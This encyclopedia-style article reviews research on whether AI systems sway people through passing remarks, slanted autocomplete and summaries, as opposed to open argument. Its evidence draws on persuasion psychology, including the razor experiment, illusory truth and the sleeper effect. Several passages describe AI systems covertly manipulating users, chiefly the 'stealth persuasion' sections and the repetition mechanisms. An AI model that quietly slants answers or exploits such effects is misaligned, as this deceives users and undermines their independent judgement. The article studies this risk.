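# AI persuasion through incidental exposure rather than argument

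## What it means for AI to persuade without argument

AI persuasion means changing what people think or do through text, speech or images that an AI system generates. In most studies of it, researchers pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot that argues for one side, then measure how far their opinions move. But people also encounter AI-generated text while doing something else, such as writing an email or looking up a fact, and this text can favor one view of a public question without arguing for it at any length. Researchers disagree about whether this incidental influence is the larger risk. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about terms, because "persuasion without argument" can describe how a message reaches someone or how that person thinks about it.

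AI has several opportunities to persuade someone incidentally in an ordinary day. In the morning, someone asks a chatbot how to get through the month on less pay. The reply covers rent, food and subscriptions, and adds near the end that a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) would ease budgets like this one. At work, the same person begins an email about a proposed road charge, and the mail program suggests ending the sentence with "which would make the city centre much more pleasant". The person can accept the suggestion with one keystroke. In the evening, they search for the date of a local vote and see an AI-written summary above the links, with two sentences on the supporters' case and half a sentence on the opponents'.

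The budgeting scene is close to real use. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (2026), Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. The result shows that people act on what they read in this kind of conversation, but they had asked for advice, so it does not show that a stray political remark would influence them.

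Persuasion is overt when a conversation is openly about an issue and argues for one side. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of persuasion in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and found that AI systems changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The persuaders had 8 to 15 minutes on a topic chosen in advance, as Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Incidental exposure is meeting persuasive content while doing something else, without having sought it. It is stealth persuasion if somebody has inserted that content into ordinary use of an AI system without disclosing it.

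### Attitudes and the two routes

An attitude is how favourably a person judges a thing, and studies usually measure it by agreement on a numbered scale. Someone who answers 4 out of 5 to "the government should provide a basic income" has a mildly favourable attitude. If they answer 5 after reading a message, their attitude has moved by one point. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, define persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication. Under this definition, a message can persuade without containing an argument or being intended to persuade.

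Their central concept is elaboration, which is how much a person thinks about the content of a message. They illustrate it with a finance minister's proposal to reform taxes. One citizen goes to the library, consults a tax lawyer, recalculates the household's taxes under the new rules and lists the pros and cons. Another supports the plan because the minister seems credible, or rejects it because it contains the words "tax increase". Elaboration runs on a continuum from no thought about a message to careful thought about every point in it, and most people fall between these two citizens. Where a person falls depends on motivation (whether the issue matters to them and whether they know that someone is trying to persuade them) and on ability (whether they know enough and whether something is distracting them).

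Petty and Cacioppo call it the central route when people change their attitudes because they have weighed a message's arguments, and the peripheral route when they do so with little thought about the arguments. Peripheral change often comes from a peripheral cue, a feature that persuades people without their considering whether it is a good reason. A common example is a famous athlete in an advertisement, and Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann built a well-known experiment around one in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983). The number of arguments can also be a cue, as when a reader sees nine reasons for a claim and concludes that it must have some merit without judging the reasons themselves.

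The theory suggests that incidental messages will receive little thought. A person working out a budget has a reason to check the sums but hardly any reason to examine an aside about social policy. People in a debate also know that others are trying to persuade them, while an aside comes with no such warning. Petty and Cacioppo even allow that an attitude may change without the person's awareness, but only when motivation and ability are very low and a strong good or bad feeling becomes attached to the position. The peripheral route may not be the most worrying one, however, because the theory predicts that attitudes formed mainly from cues fade sooner, give way more easily to opposing messages and predict behaviour less well than attitudes formed by weighing arguments.

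### Two ways of stating the size of an effect

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely answers spread around the average. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a message that lifts the average from 3.0 to 3.28 has an effect of 0.2 SD (0.28 divided by 1.4). If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message is more favourable than about 58% of those who did not.

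An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a condition, including those who never received the message. For example, 1,000 people might use a chatbot instructed to mention a policy whenever a conversation allows it. If 600 of them receive the remark and each shifts by 0.10 SD, while the other 400 do not shift, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.06 SD. Dividing this by 0.6, the share who received the remark, gives the 0.10 SD effect on those people, provided the instructions did not affect the other 400 in some other way.

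Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A psychologist studying how strong the remark is needs 0.10, while a regulator studying the instruction's effect on the whole user base needs 0.06, which accounts for reach, the share of people who receive a persuasive message at all. In a paid survey experiment, nearly everyone receives the message, so the two figures are almost the same.

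### How a message arrives and how people process it

How a person encounters a message is separate from how carefully they think about it, though discussions of AI influence often conflate the two. A person may seek a message out, as in a debate, or come across it incidentally, as in a passing remark. In either case, they may weigh its arguments (the central route) or give them little thought (the peripheral route).

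| | Person weighs the arguments | Person gives the arguments little thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Person sought the message** | A voter asks a chatbot for the case for and against a rent cap, and checks the reasons | A person who knows little about rent caps debates one with a chatbot for ten minutes and gives way because the replies are so long and detailed |
| **Message arrives incidentally** | A budgeting answer mentions one reason for a basic income, and the reader stops to consider whether it is a good one | A writer accepts a suggested phrase that favours a road charge, with attention on finishing the email |

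The columns are the ends of a continuum, and real cases fall between them. The rows also don't cover every case. A study participant paid to discuss rent caps has neither sought out the topic nor come across it by accident, so a laboratory debate is only a proxy for one that a user would choose to have.

Experiments from the 1980s give some support to the claim that a debate can persuade by its length. In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) asked 120 psychology students to read an interview with a speaker who opposed preserving the environment. Every version gave three arguments with essentially the same information, but each argument ran to about 160 words in the long version and roughly half that in the short one. Students who had earlier listed few facts or experiences about the subject ended up about a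 point and a half closer to the speaker's view, on a 15-point scale, after reading the long version than after the short one. Among students who had listed many, length made almost no difference, and strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones. The finding is only suggestive, because the groups had just 8 to 14 students each and the test of whether length mattered more to the less knowledgeable students fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wood and colleagues also cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with a message of nine arguments than with one of three.

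Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage AI systems had in the chatbot debates to how quickly the systems produced large quantities of information. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached human experts could tie with it. The additional information may have given participants more good reasons to weigh, or it may have persuaded them through longer replies that looked authoritative. The result fits both explanations, and distinguishing between them would require an experiment that varies the quality of the arguments separately from their quantity.

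People may also push back less in an open conversation when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to an AI chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince a machine. Exercise timing is a mild topic, and participants may have thought of objections they didn't type. Still, the result weakens the common assumption that open persuasion makes people wary and only hidden persuasion works.

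The distinction between legitimate and illegitimate influence does not match the table either. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) separate rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. A chatbot that slips a true and relevant reason into a budgeting answer, on undisclosed instructions from its owner, is a difficult case because the content is rational but the delivery is covert.

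### Three claims inside the thesis

The proposition that incidental influence is the larger risk contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that a passing remark moves a person more than the same time spent on open argument, because the person does not argue back. Testing this requires comparing both kinds of message on the same issue, with the same measure of attitude. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) made a similar comparison in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They found that a single overt conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks with a chatbot that argued only in passing.

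Another claim is that incidental influence could matter more than argument across a population because it reaches more people. A message with a tenth of a debate's effect on each person has a larger total effect if it reaches more than ten times as many people, so this claim could hold even if the claim about strength is false. It needs different evidence, on how often AI systems produce slanted content in ordinary use and how many people read it.

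The remaining claim is that incidental influence is harder to notice and resist. People can notice an influence and still be swayed by it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which attitudes moved toward the position of slanted writing suggestions, and most participants were unaware of the slant. But awareness may not protect people much. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan point out in *Can AI persuade us?* that readers who know that AI-generated content is around may still take fluency and confidence as signs of expertise. A study that only asks people whether they noticed a bias therefore doesn't test whether they can resist it.

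### Who leans which way

Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University and a co-author of the autocomplete study, emphasizes influence that people don't notice. Naaman calls this "latent persuasion" (Fortune, 2024) and describes slanted writing suggestions as "the subtlest of manipulations" (Science News Explores, *Sneaky*). The Yale sociologist Daniel Karell is concerned with answers that nobody designed to persuade. Karell worked with Shu and other colleagues (2026) on *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, a study of how AI-written accounts of historical events affect readers. Karell describes the effects as modest but conjectures that they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts (AlphaGalileo, *AI's hidden bias*).

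In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that short encounters with strangers rarely change important beliefs, partly because evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in that way. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, but they are limited by the number of hours they can give. An AI companion or assistant doesn't have that limit, and Barnes compared its possible effect to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse. Users would see an assistant give correct answers on everyday matters they can check, come to rely on it for matters they can't, and eventually let it filter their news. Barnes thought this was technically possible but gave it only a 30% chance of arriving early enough to matter before much more capable AI did, and called the figure "very made-up".

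Sceptics mostly start from the difficulty of getting people's attention. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign of large effects in elections or on social media, and notes that participants in experiments volunteer attention that real audiences withhold. Linch reaches a similar judgement more hesitantly. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers contributed to the largest chatbot debate studies, also says it is unclear whether people would have such long conversations outside a survey.

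This is a strong objection to overt persuasion, but it has less force against incidental exposure, since a remark inside a budgeting answer reaches a user who is already reading. Tadepalli sets aside cases such as an AI system that controls what a platform recommends. Velez and colleagues raise more relevant doubts, because they tested passing remarks directly. They conclude that persuasion that is both effective and undetected may be hard to achieve by changing a chatbot's instructions alone. They add that they deliberately kept their instruction restrained and did not retrain the model to be more persuasive.

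## The 1983 razor advertisement experiment and the two routes to persuasion

The elaboration likelihood model, Petty and Cacioppo's theory of the central and peripheral routes to persuasion, is the main theoretical reason to expect that people can be swayed by things they barely attend to. In a well-known 1983 test of the model, Petty and colleagues showed 160 undergraduates at the University of Missouri an advertisement for a fictitious disposable razor called Edge. They wanted to find out when people judge a product by an advertisement's arguments and when they judge it by the people who appear in the advertisement.

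Each student read a booklet of 12 magazine advertisements at their own pace. Ten were real, and Edge came sixth. The researchers varied three things, which made eight versions of the booklet, and 20 students read each version:

- **Involvement**, or how much the product mattered to the reader. Half the students expected to choose a free razor afterwards and read that Edge would soon be on trial in their own city. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge was on trial only on the East Coast.
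- **Argument strength.** The strong version listed five claims such as a coating that prevents nicks and a test in which Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak version included the claims that the razor floats in water and "can only be used once but will be memorable".
- **The endorser.** The pictures showed either two popular athletes, a golfer and a tennis player, or two ordinary-looking people from Bakersfield, California. In earlier testing, most people had considered fame irrelevant to the merits of a razor, so it could serve as a peripheral cue.

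Students then rated the razor on three scales from −4 to +4, which the researchers averaged.

| Average rating of the razor | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Low involvement, ordinary people | −0.12 | 0.96 |
| Low involvement, athletes | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| High involvement, ordinary people | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| High involvement, athletes | −1.36 | 1.80 |

The athletes raised the rating by about 1.1 points among students who expected a toothpaste, but made no reliable difference among those who expected a razor. Strong arguments raised ratings by about 3.1 points in the razor group and 0.9 points in the toothpaste group. Both of these differences between the groups, called interactions, were statistically significant. The 0.9-point increase means that students with no stake in razors still took some notice of the arguments, so low involvement reduces scrutiny without removing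 it.

The athletes made the razor more likeable but did not make students more willing to buy it. Strong arguments raised the average intention to buy from 1.68 to 2.23 on a four-point scale. Liking also correlated more strongly with intention to buy in the razor group (0.59) than in the toothpaste group (0.36), although that difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

On average, students could recall fewer than two of the five claims, and how much they remembered had no relation to how much they liked the razor. A survey of what people recall from a message may therefore miss an effect on their attitudes.

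Even the low-involvement students were more attentive than someone who comes across a remark in a chatbot's answer, because they knew they would be evaluating advertisements. The experiment also used razors rather than a political issue, though the basic pattern extends to public questions. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) found the same pattern with a message about an issue, using the source's expertise as the cue.

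### What the model predicts

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* sets out the theory in seven postulates. The theory assumes that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot examine every message. Careful thought takes both motivation and ability, so someone who cares about a tax reform but cannot follow the details may have to rely on the minister's credibility. The less closely people examine a message, the more cues like this influence them. Petty and Cacioppo compare the process to a multiple-choice exam. A student who knows the subject weighs each option, while an unprepared student relies on cues such as an answer's position in the list.

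A feature of a message can be an argument, be a cue, or affect how much a person thinks and in which direction. Petty and Cacioppo learned this from an earlier experiment with a shampoo advertisement, in which attractive endorsers persuaded involved students as much as uninvolved ones. They concluded afterwards that the endorsers' hair had worked as evidence for the shampoo, so they chose athletes for the razor. A respected source may give a moderately interested reader a reason to read on carefully, rather than serving as evidence or a shortcut. This flexibility helps the model explain conflicting results but also makes it hard to refute, since researchers can reassign a feature's role after seeing the data.

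The model also allows for biased elaboration, in which people think hard about a message but mostly produce thoughts that favour the side they already hold. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes a study in the journal *Cognition*, which found that people's prior beliefs influenced their judgements of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

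The last postulate, that attitudes formed from cues are weaker and shorter-lived, counts against the idea that incidental influence is the larger risk. Petty and Cacioppo explain the difference by the mental work involved. People weigh an argument by comparing it with what they already know, and each comparison strengthens the links between the attitude and that knowledge. The attitude then comes to mind more easily, and they have reasons ready when someone challenges it. Feeling that they have thought the question through may also make them more confident. A person who favours a road charge only because a credible source seemed to like it has made a single association, and has few reasons to give when a neighbour objects.

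Suppose a debate and a passing remark each move someone by 0.2 SD today. If the person weighed the arguments in the debate but barely thought about the remark, the model predicts that more of the debate's effect than the remark's will remain next month. Passing remarks would then need a larger initial effect, a wider reach or regular repetition to matter as much.

The razor experiment could not test this because it measured attitudes only once, minutes after exposure. Direct evidence on resistance also doesn't fit the theory neatly. In a thesis, Isaac Lindenberger tested whether thinking, or merely feeling that one has thought, protects an attitude, and found no clear evidence that either did. The feeling of having thought had a marginal effect opposite to the prediction. Lindenberger suggests that the manipulations may have been too weak, so the prediction remains open.

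### The number of arguments as a cue

For AI-generated text, length may be a more relevant cue than a celebrity, because a chatbot can easily produce a long list of reasons. In their 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo compared three arguments with nine and concluded that uninvolved readers follow the rule "the more the better", so they agree more with a longer list even when its arguments are weak. Involved readers go by the quality of the arguments instead.

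An earlier experiment points the other way. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave students two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. Six arguments persuaded more than two only among students who expected to discuss the topic later. Uninvolved students responded to the speaker's likeability, not the number of arguments. The results for careful readers are compatible if Chaiken's longer list gave them more real evidence, but the two experiments still conflict on whether careless readers respond to length at all.

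Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, a project running from 2026 to 2029, concerns the common advice to give motivated audiences strong arguments and unmotivated audiences many arguments. The team describes the classic study behind this advice, which is probably the 1984 experiment, as hardly replicated. They plan two exact replications, two approximate ones and a meta-analysis, which statistically pools all the results.

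More recent work suggests that long lists can backfire. In *"Top 10" reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia studied lists that public agencies and a non-profit had written to persuade people to stop smoking, vote or exercise. Across four studies, adding mildly strong reasons to the strong ones made the appeals less persuasive. As *"Top 10" reasons* points out, earlier tests of the model missed this possibility because they compared strong arguments only with false or misleading ones.

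Giving many arguments may also make readers suspicious. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that it makes a message's source look both more expert and more intent on persuading. Readers' reactions may depend largely on what is normal in the setting. An account of similar research from the Rotman School of Management gives the example of a reviewer who may look biased for listing ten reasons in a restaurant review on a site where three are usual. Chatbot users are used to long answers, so they may be less suspicious of length, but none of these experiments tested that.

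### Rival explanations

Some psychologists doubt that there are two routes. In 1999 Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson proposed a single process, in which people use both cues and arguments as evidence for their conclusions. "Athletes use this razor, so it must be good" has the same form as "this razor has a non-slip handle, so it must be good". On this view, cues seem to work on inattentive people only because researchers usually make them short and simple, while arguments are longer and take more effort. The razor advertisement fits this criticism, since a reader can take in a photograph at a glance but has to read five claims.

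Petty and colleagues had already accepted part of this point in 1983. They wrote that a picture can be an argument, as when a kitten in a tissue advertisement conveys softness, and that words can be a cue. Researchers still dispute whether weighing the merits of a proposal is a distinct kind of thinking or just more of the same kind of thinking. This matters for incidental AI influence because, if Kruglanski and Thompson are right, a short and simple reason inside an answer about something else could persuade an inattentive reader as a reason rather than as a cue.

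In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff preferred the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's theory that mental capacity expands with the demands on it, so that an involved person might attend to both cues and arguments. A reviewer of the razor study had similarly worried that students lacked the capacity to evaluate both and had to pick one. Petty and colleagues answered that students set their own pace, and that those who expected a razor recognised and liked the athletes as much as the others did but did not let that liking affect their view of the razor.

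Another criticism is about how the experiments define a weak argument. Researchers usually run a pretest and label an argument weak if it provokes mostly unfavourable thoughts, as *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* explains. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) concluded from their own experiment that this method mixes how strongly an argument supports its claim with how desirable the thing it describes is. "Floats in water" is hardly a reason to buy a razor. The 3.1-point gap therefore shows that people notice absurd claims when they care about the product, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would notice a plausible but one-sided sentence from an AI system.

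### The replication record

The best-documented dispute concerns a related 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, who compared students high and low in need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys thinking. Students read strong or weak arguments for compulsory final exams, and the strength of the arguments made more difference to those who enjoyed thinking. Many Labs 3, a large 2016 replication project, repeated the test with 2,365 participants. They still rated strong arguments above weak ones, but their need for cognition had no detectable effect on the size of that gap. The replication database FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records the outcome as mixed.

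Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication's methods had limitations, such as measuring need for cognition with only six questions. In 2017, Luttrell, Petty and Xu compared a revised procedure with the Many Labs 3 procedure and found the original pattern only with the revised one. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. The revised procedure again produced the pattern, but the effect was much smaller than Luttrell, Petty and Xu had estimated, and there was no reliable evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 procedure (p = 0.135).

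The interaction appears to be real, but so small that an experiment with 20 people per group would often miss it. Other tests have supported the theory more strongly. Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis found that argument quality generally matters more when people think more. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* reported two experiments that found the same for personal involvement, though it described earlier results as somewhat unstable. The direction of the model's central claim is therefore better established than the large effects reported in the razor study.

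### Predictions for influence that gets little attention

Applied to AI systems, the model predicts that a passing remark or a slanted phrase will most easily sway people on questions they know and care little about. The shifts in opinion should usually be small, and should depend more on how expert or fluent the text seems than on the quality of any reason given. They should also be only weakly tied to what people do, as the athletes' effect was.

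A reader may still be highly involved with the subject of a remark placed inside a useful answer. Someone working out how to live on less pay has a personal stake in a basic income, and may stop to examine a sentence about it. In the razor study, participants with a personal stake had a clearly unfavourable view of the razor when the advertisement argued for it badly, while the others had a mildly favourable one. A poor argument in a budgeting answer could fail for the same reason.

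Most of these shifts should fade unless something renews them. Petty and Cacioppo thought that constant reminders, such as repeated advertisements and political posters, might sustain a cue-based attitude long enough for someone to buy a product or vote for a candidate. The person then has more reason to think about what they hear about that product or candidate, and that thinking can produce a lasting attitude. An AI assistant that people use every day could supply such reminders if its slant stayed consistent across conversations.

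## Repetition and delay: mere exposure, illusory truth and the sleeper effect

If the influence of a passing remark usually fades, repetition is an obvious way to renew it. Psychologists have studied how repetition affects liking (the mere-exposure effect) and belief (the illusory truth effect). They have also studied the sleeper effect, in which a message that people at first distrust becomes more influential over time without being repeated, as their reason for distrusting it loses its effect. These effects matter for AI systems because people may use the same assistant every day and may soon forget a warning label they saw on its output.

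### Mere exposure

The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to make people like it more. *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1965), a technical report that preceded a well-known 1968 paper, defined "mere" exposure as a condition that makes a thing accessible to perception. The exposure does not have to come with a reward or an argument.

Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes Zajonc's 1968 experiments, in which English speakers rated made-up words, unfamiliar ideographs and pictures of men after seeing each one between 0 and 25 times. They guessed how good the meaning of each word or ideograph was, or how much they would like each man. Ratings rose with the number of exposures. Zajonc also compared 154 pairs of opposites and found that the more favourable word tended to be the more common one. That comparison is weaker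 evidence that exposure increases liking, because people may talk more about things they already like.

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, equivalent to a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The effect was larger when people saw the items too briefly to recognise them later, so exposure can increase liking even when people don't remember it.

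Liking typically rises and then falls as exposures accumulate, according to a 2017 analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues that pooled 268 curves from 81 articles. They found this pattern for things people saw but not for sounds. An assistant that brought up the same policy every day could therefore pass the point where repetition makes people like the policy more.

The usual explanation is processing fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. A familiar word takes less effort to process than a new one, and people mistake this ease for a quality of the word. This explanation may be incomplete, because *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments in which liking for letters, made-up words and abstract images grew more when people mentally rehearsed them, which the fluency account does not predict. If this kind of attention strengthens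 the effect, a remark that someone skims past may gain less from repetition than the laboratory figures suggest.

A larger problem for political persuasion is that most of these items were neutral and new. Most adults already have some view of taxes or immigration, and reasons for it, which they would not have for a made-up word. The findings apply more directly to a little-known candidate's name or a new brand, which an AI system could mention many times without saying anything in its favour. They give much less reason to expect repeated mentions of a road charge to win over someone who already opposes it. Velez and colleagues found no build-up over eight weeks of passing remarks on political issues.

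### Illusory truth

Repetition also makes claims seem truer. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true. The students did this three times, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time and the rest were new. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7, while the ratings of new statements hardly changed.

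Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) give the most recent estimate of the effect in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People judged repeated statements truer than new ones by 0.37 SD, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The correction matters because an earlier review had found statistically significant results in 96% of studies, which suggests that many studies without significant results were never published.

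Knowing the facts only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed people statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made such statements seem somewhat truer, even to people who could give the right answer on a later test, though it did not convince them that Scots wear saris.

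Ye and colleagues' most relevant comparison for incidental exposure is between groups who did different things when they first encountered a statement. The effect was 0.42 SD among people doing an unrelated task, 0.47 among people who simply read or listened, and only 0.10 among people who judged whether each statement was true. Someone finishing an email or planning a budget is doing an unrelated task, so these results support the idea that claims met in passing can gain credibility because people don't stop to check them.

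Other results in the meta-analysis suggest a smaller effect outside the laboratory. Repetition raised the perceived truth of news headlines by only 0.17 SD, compared with 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia. Researchers usually choose trivia that people cannot judge as true or false, while headlines often contain clues about whether they are true. Ye and colleagues also note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer.

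Chatbots rarely repeat a sentence word for word, but this may not weaken the illusory truth effect. In the meta-analysis, repeating only the gist of a statement produced an effect of 0.63 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for exact repetition. The difference was not statistically significant and the gist figure rests on 16 results, so the safest conclusion is that paraphrasing also works. The meta-analysis did not compare claims written by AI systems with claims written by people. If fluency drives the effect, authorship should matter mainly when readers notice it and doubt the claim because of it.

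The illusory truth effect probably weakens with time. *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021) tested people at intervals from a few minutes to a month and found that the effect shrank. The paper predicted this result if people believe repeated claims because they are easy to process, since ease depends on recent exposure. If people instead believe them because they have forgotten where they first saw them, the effect should grow as that memory fades. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.46 SD with no delay and 0.25 SD after more than a week, but the difference was not reliable once they accounted for other features of the studies.

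These studies all measured belief in a claim, not attitudes. A reader might find it slightly more plausible that road charges cut traffic by a fifth and still dislike the charges because of the cost.

### The sleeper effect

US Army researchers first reported a sleeper effect after the Second World War. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield measured soldiers' opinions either five days or nine weeks after a propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. One of their explanations was that soldiers forgot the source of the material sooner than the material itself.

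Hovland and Walter Weiss tested this idea in 1951 with articles from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. For an article on atomic submarines, the sources were a nuclear physicist and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trustworthy sources persuaded more at first, but a month later the difference had disappeared. *Persuasion and attitude change*, from the online textbook Intropsych, says readers could no longer name the source by then, but *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports that most still could. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people remember both the message and the source but gradually stop connecting them.

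If a trusted message is at first more persuasive than a distrusted one and the difference later disappears, that is weak evidence for a sleeper effect. The distrusted message may have gained influence, which researchers call an absolute sleeper effect, or the trusted message may have lost influence until it was no more persuasive than the distrusted one, which they call a relative sleeper effect. People end up more persuaded than they were at first only in an absolute sleeper effect.

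By the 1970s some psychologists doubted that the absolute effect existed. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) pointed out that no earlier study had found a statistically significant increase in agreement over time among people who received a message from a distrusted source. They ran seven replications with 656 people, using messages that opposed the wide use of penicillin or routine medical check-ups, or recommended huge doses of vitamin C. Opinions among people who heard a distrusted source stayed flat over about two weeks. Together, the replications had a 95% chance of detecting a half-point rise on a 15-point scale. Messages from trusted sources lost influence when people had no counterarguments ready, and Gillig and Greenwald thought that this loss could explain the earlier results.

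Pratkanis and colleagues later found conditions that could produce an absolute sleeper effect. In their clearest experiment, students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day working week and underlined the main point of each paragraph. A note from the editor then told them that new research had proved the article's conclusion false. Immediately afterwards, their opinions were close to those of students who had read an unrelated article. Six weeks later, in what seemed to be a separate telephone survey, their opinions had moved towards the article's view. Students who saw the note before the article showed no such shift. Only 8.4% of those interviewed could recall what the note said.

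From this and 16 computer-based experiments, Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the effect appears when people:

- take note of the important arguments in the message,
- receive the reason for distrust, called a discounting cue, after the message, and
- rate the trustworthiness of the source straight after receiving that cue.

The timing matters because people who already distrust an article tend to argue with it as they read, so it persuades them less and the distrust becomes part of their memory of it. If they learn of a reason to distrust it only afterwards, they have already taken in the arguments and store the warning separately.

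Pratkanis and colleagues suggest that when a warning follows a message, the two act like opposing messages that fade at different speeds. Suppose an article moves readers by 0.30 SD and a later warning cancels all of it. After six weeks, the article's influence might have fallen to 0.20 SD and the warning's to 0.05 SD, leaving readers 0.15 SD more favourable than at the start. *The continued influence effect and situation models* uses similar reasoning about corrections. People who learn early that a source is unreliable should build this into their understanding of an event, while people who learn it late should store it as a separate memory whose connection to the event decays.

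The evidence is weaker than the result on the working week suggests. Only five of the 26 tests in the computer-based experiments produced a significant sleeper effect, four of them with the cue after the message. In *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (1986), the same four psychologists had used the history of the sleeper effect as an example of confirmation bias, in which researchers keep revising a procedure until it gives the result they predicted. Their own experiments went through several such revisions, so the criticism partly applies to them.

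Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 sets of data from 24 reports and compared people's opinions soon after a message with their opinions later.

| What people received | Average change over time (SD) |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| Message alone | −0.11 |
| Message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

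Opinions rose by 0.08 SD among people who had a reason to distrust the message (a discounting cue), but they rose just as much among people who received no message. Overall, there was only a relative sleeper effect. When the cue came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about the message, opinions rose by about 0.25 SD, significantly more than among people who received no message. But most of the data on personally relevant topics with a late cue came from experiments that used articles about the four-day week. When an earlier team used an article on a traffic rule, they found no sleeper effect.

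The sleeper effect also does not fit incidental influence well, because it depends on careful thought. A reader who barely registers a remark will remember few arguments that could regain their influence later. When the cue came last but people had less ability or motivation to think, the average increases were only 0.05 to 0.11 SD, and none differed reliably from zero.

### Labels that people read and forget

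A label on AI-generated content could act as a discounting cue. For example, a chatbot might give a reason to support a basic income, followed by a note that an advocacy group paid for the message. A reader who found the reason convincing may dismiss it on seeing the note, but remember only the reason a month later. Putting the note first should reduce this risk, because the reader would approach the reason with some suspicion.

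From a label that says only "AI-generated", readers learn who or what produced the text, but not whether it is false or paid for. If the label doesn't make them trust the text less, there is no distrust to fade, so forgetting the label can't produce a sleeper effect.

Studies of false news give the closest evidence on how long labels work. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) tested three kinds of warning on false political headlines with 541 people. A warning before the headline worked very well at first. Two weeks later, when people saw the headlines again without warnings, many believed them whichever warning they had seen, though warnings shown before the headline kept a small advantage. Putting the warning first therefore seems to help, but much less than the sleeper-effect experiments would suggest. The headlines had also become familiar by the second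 survey, so illusory truth may explain part of the rise in belief.

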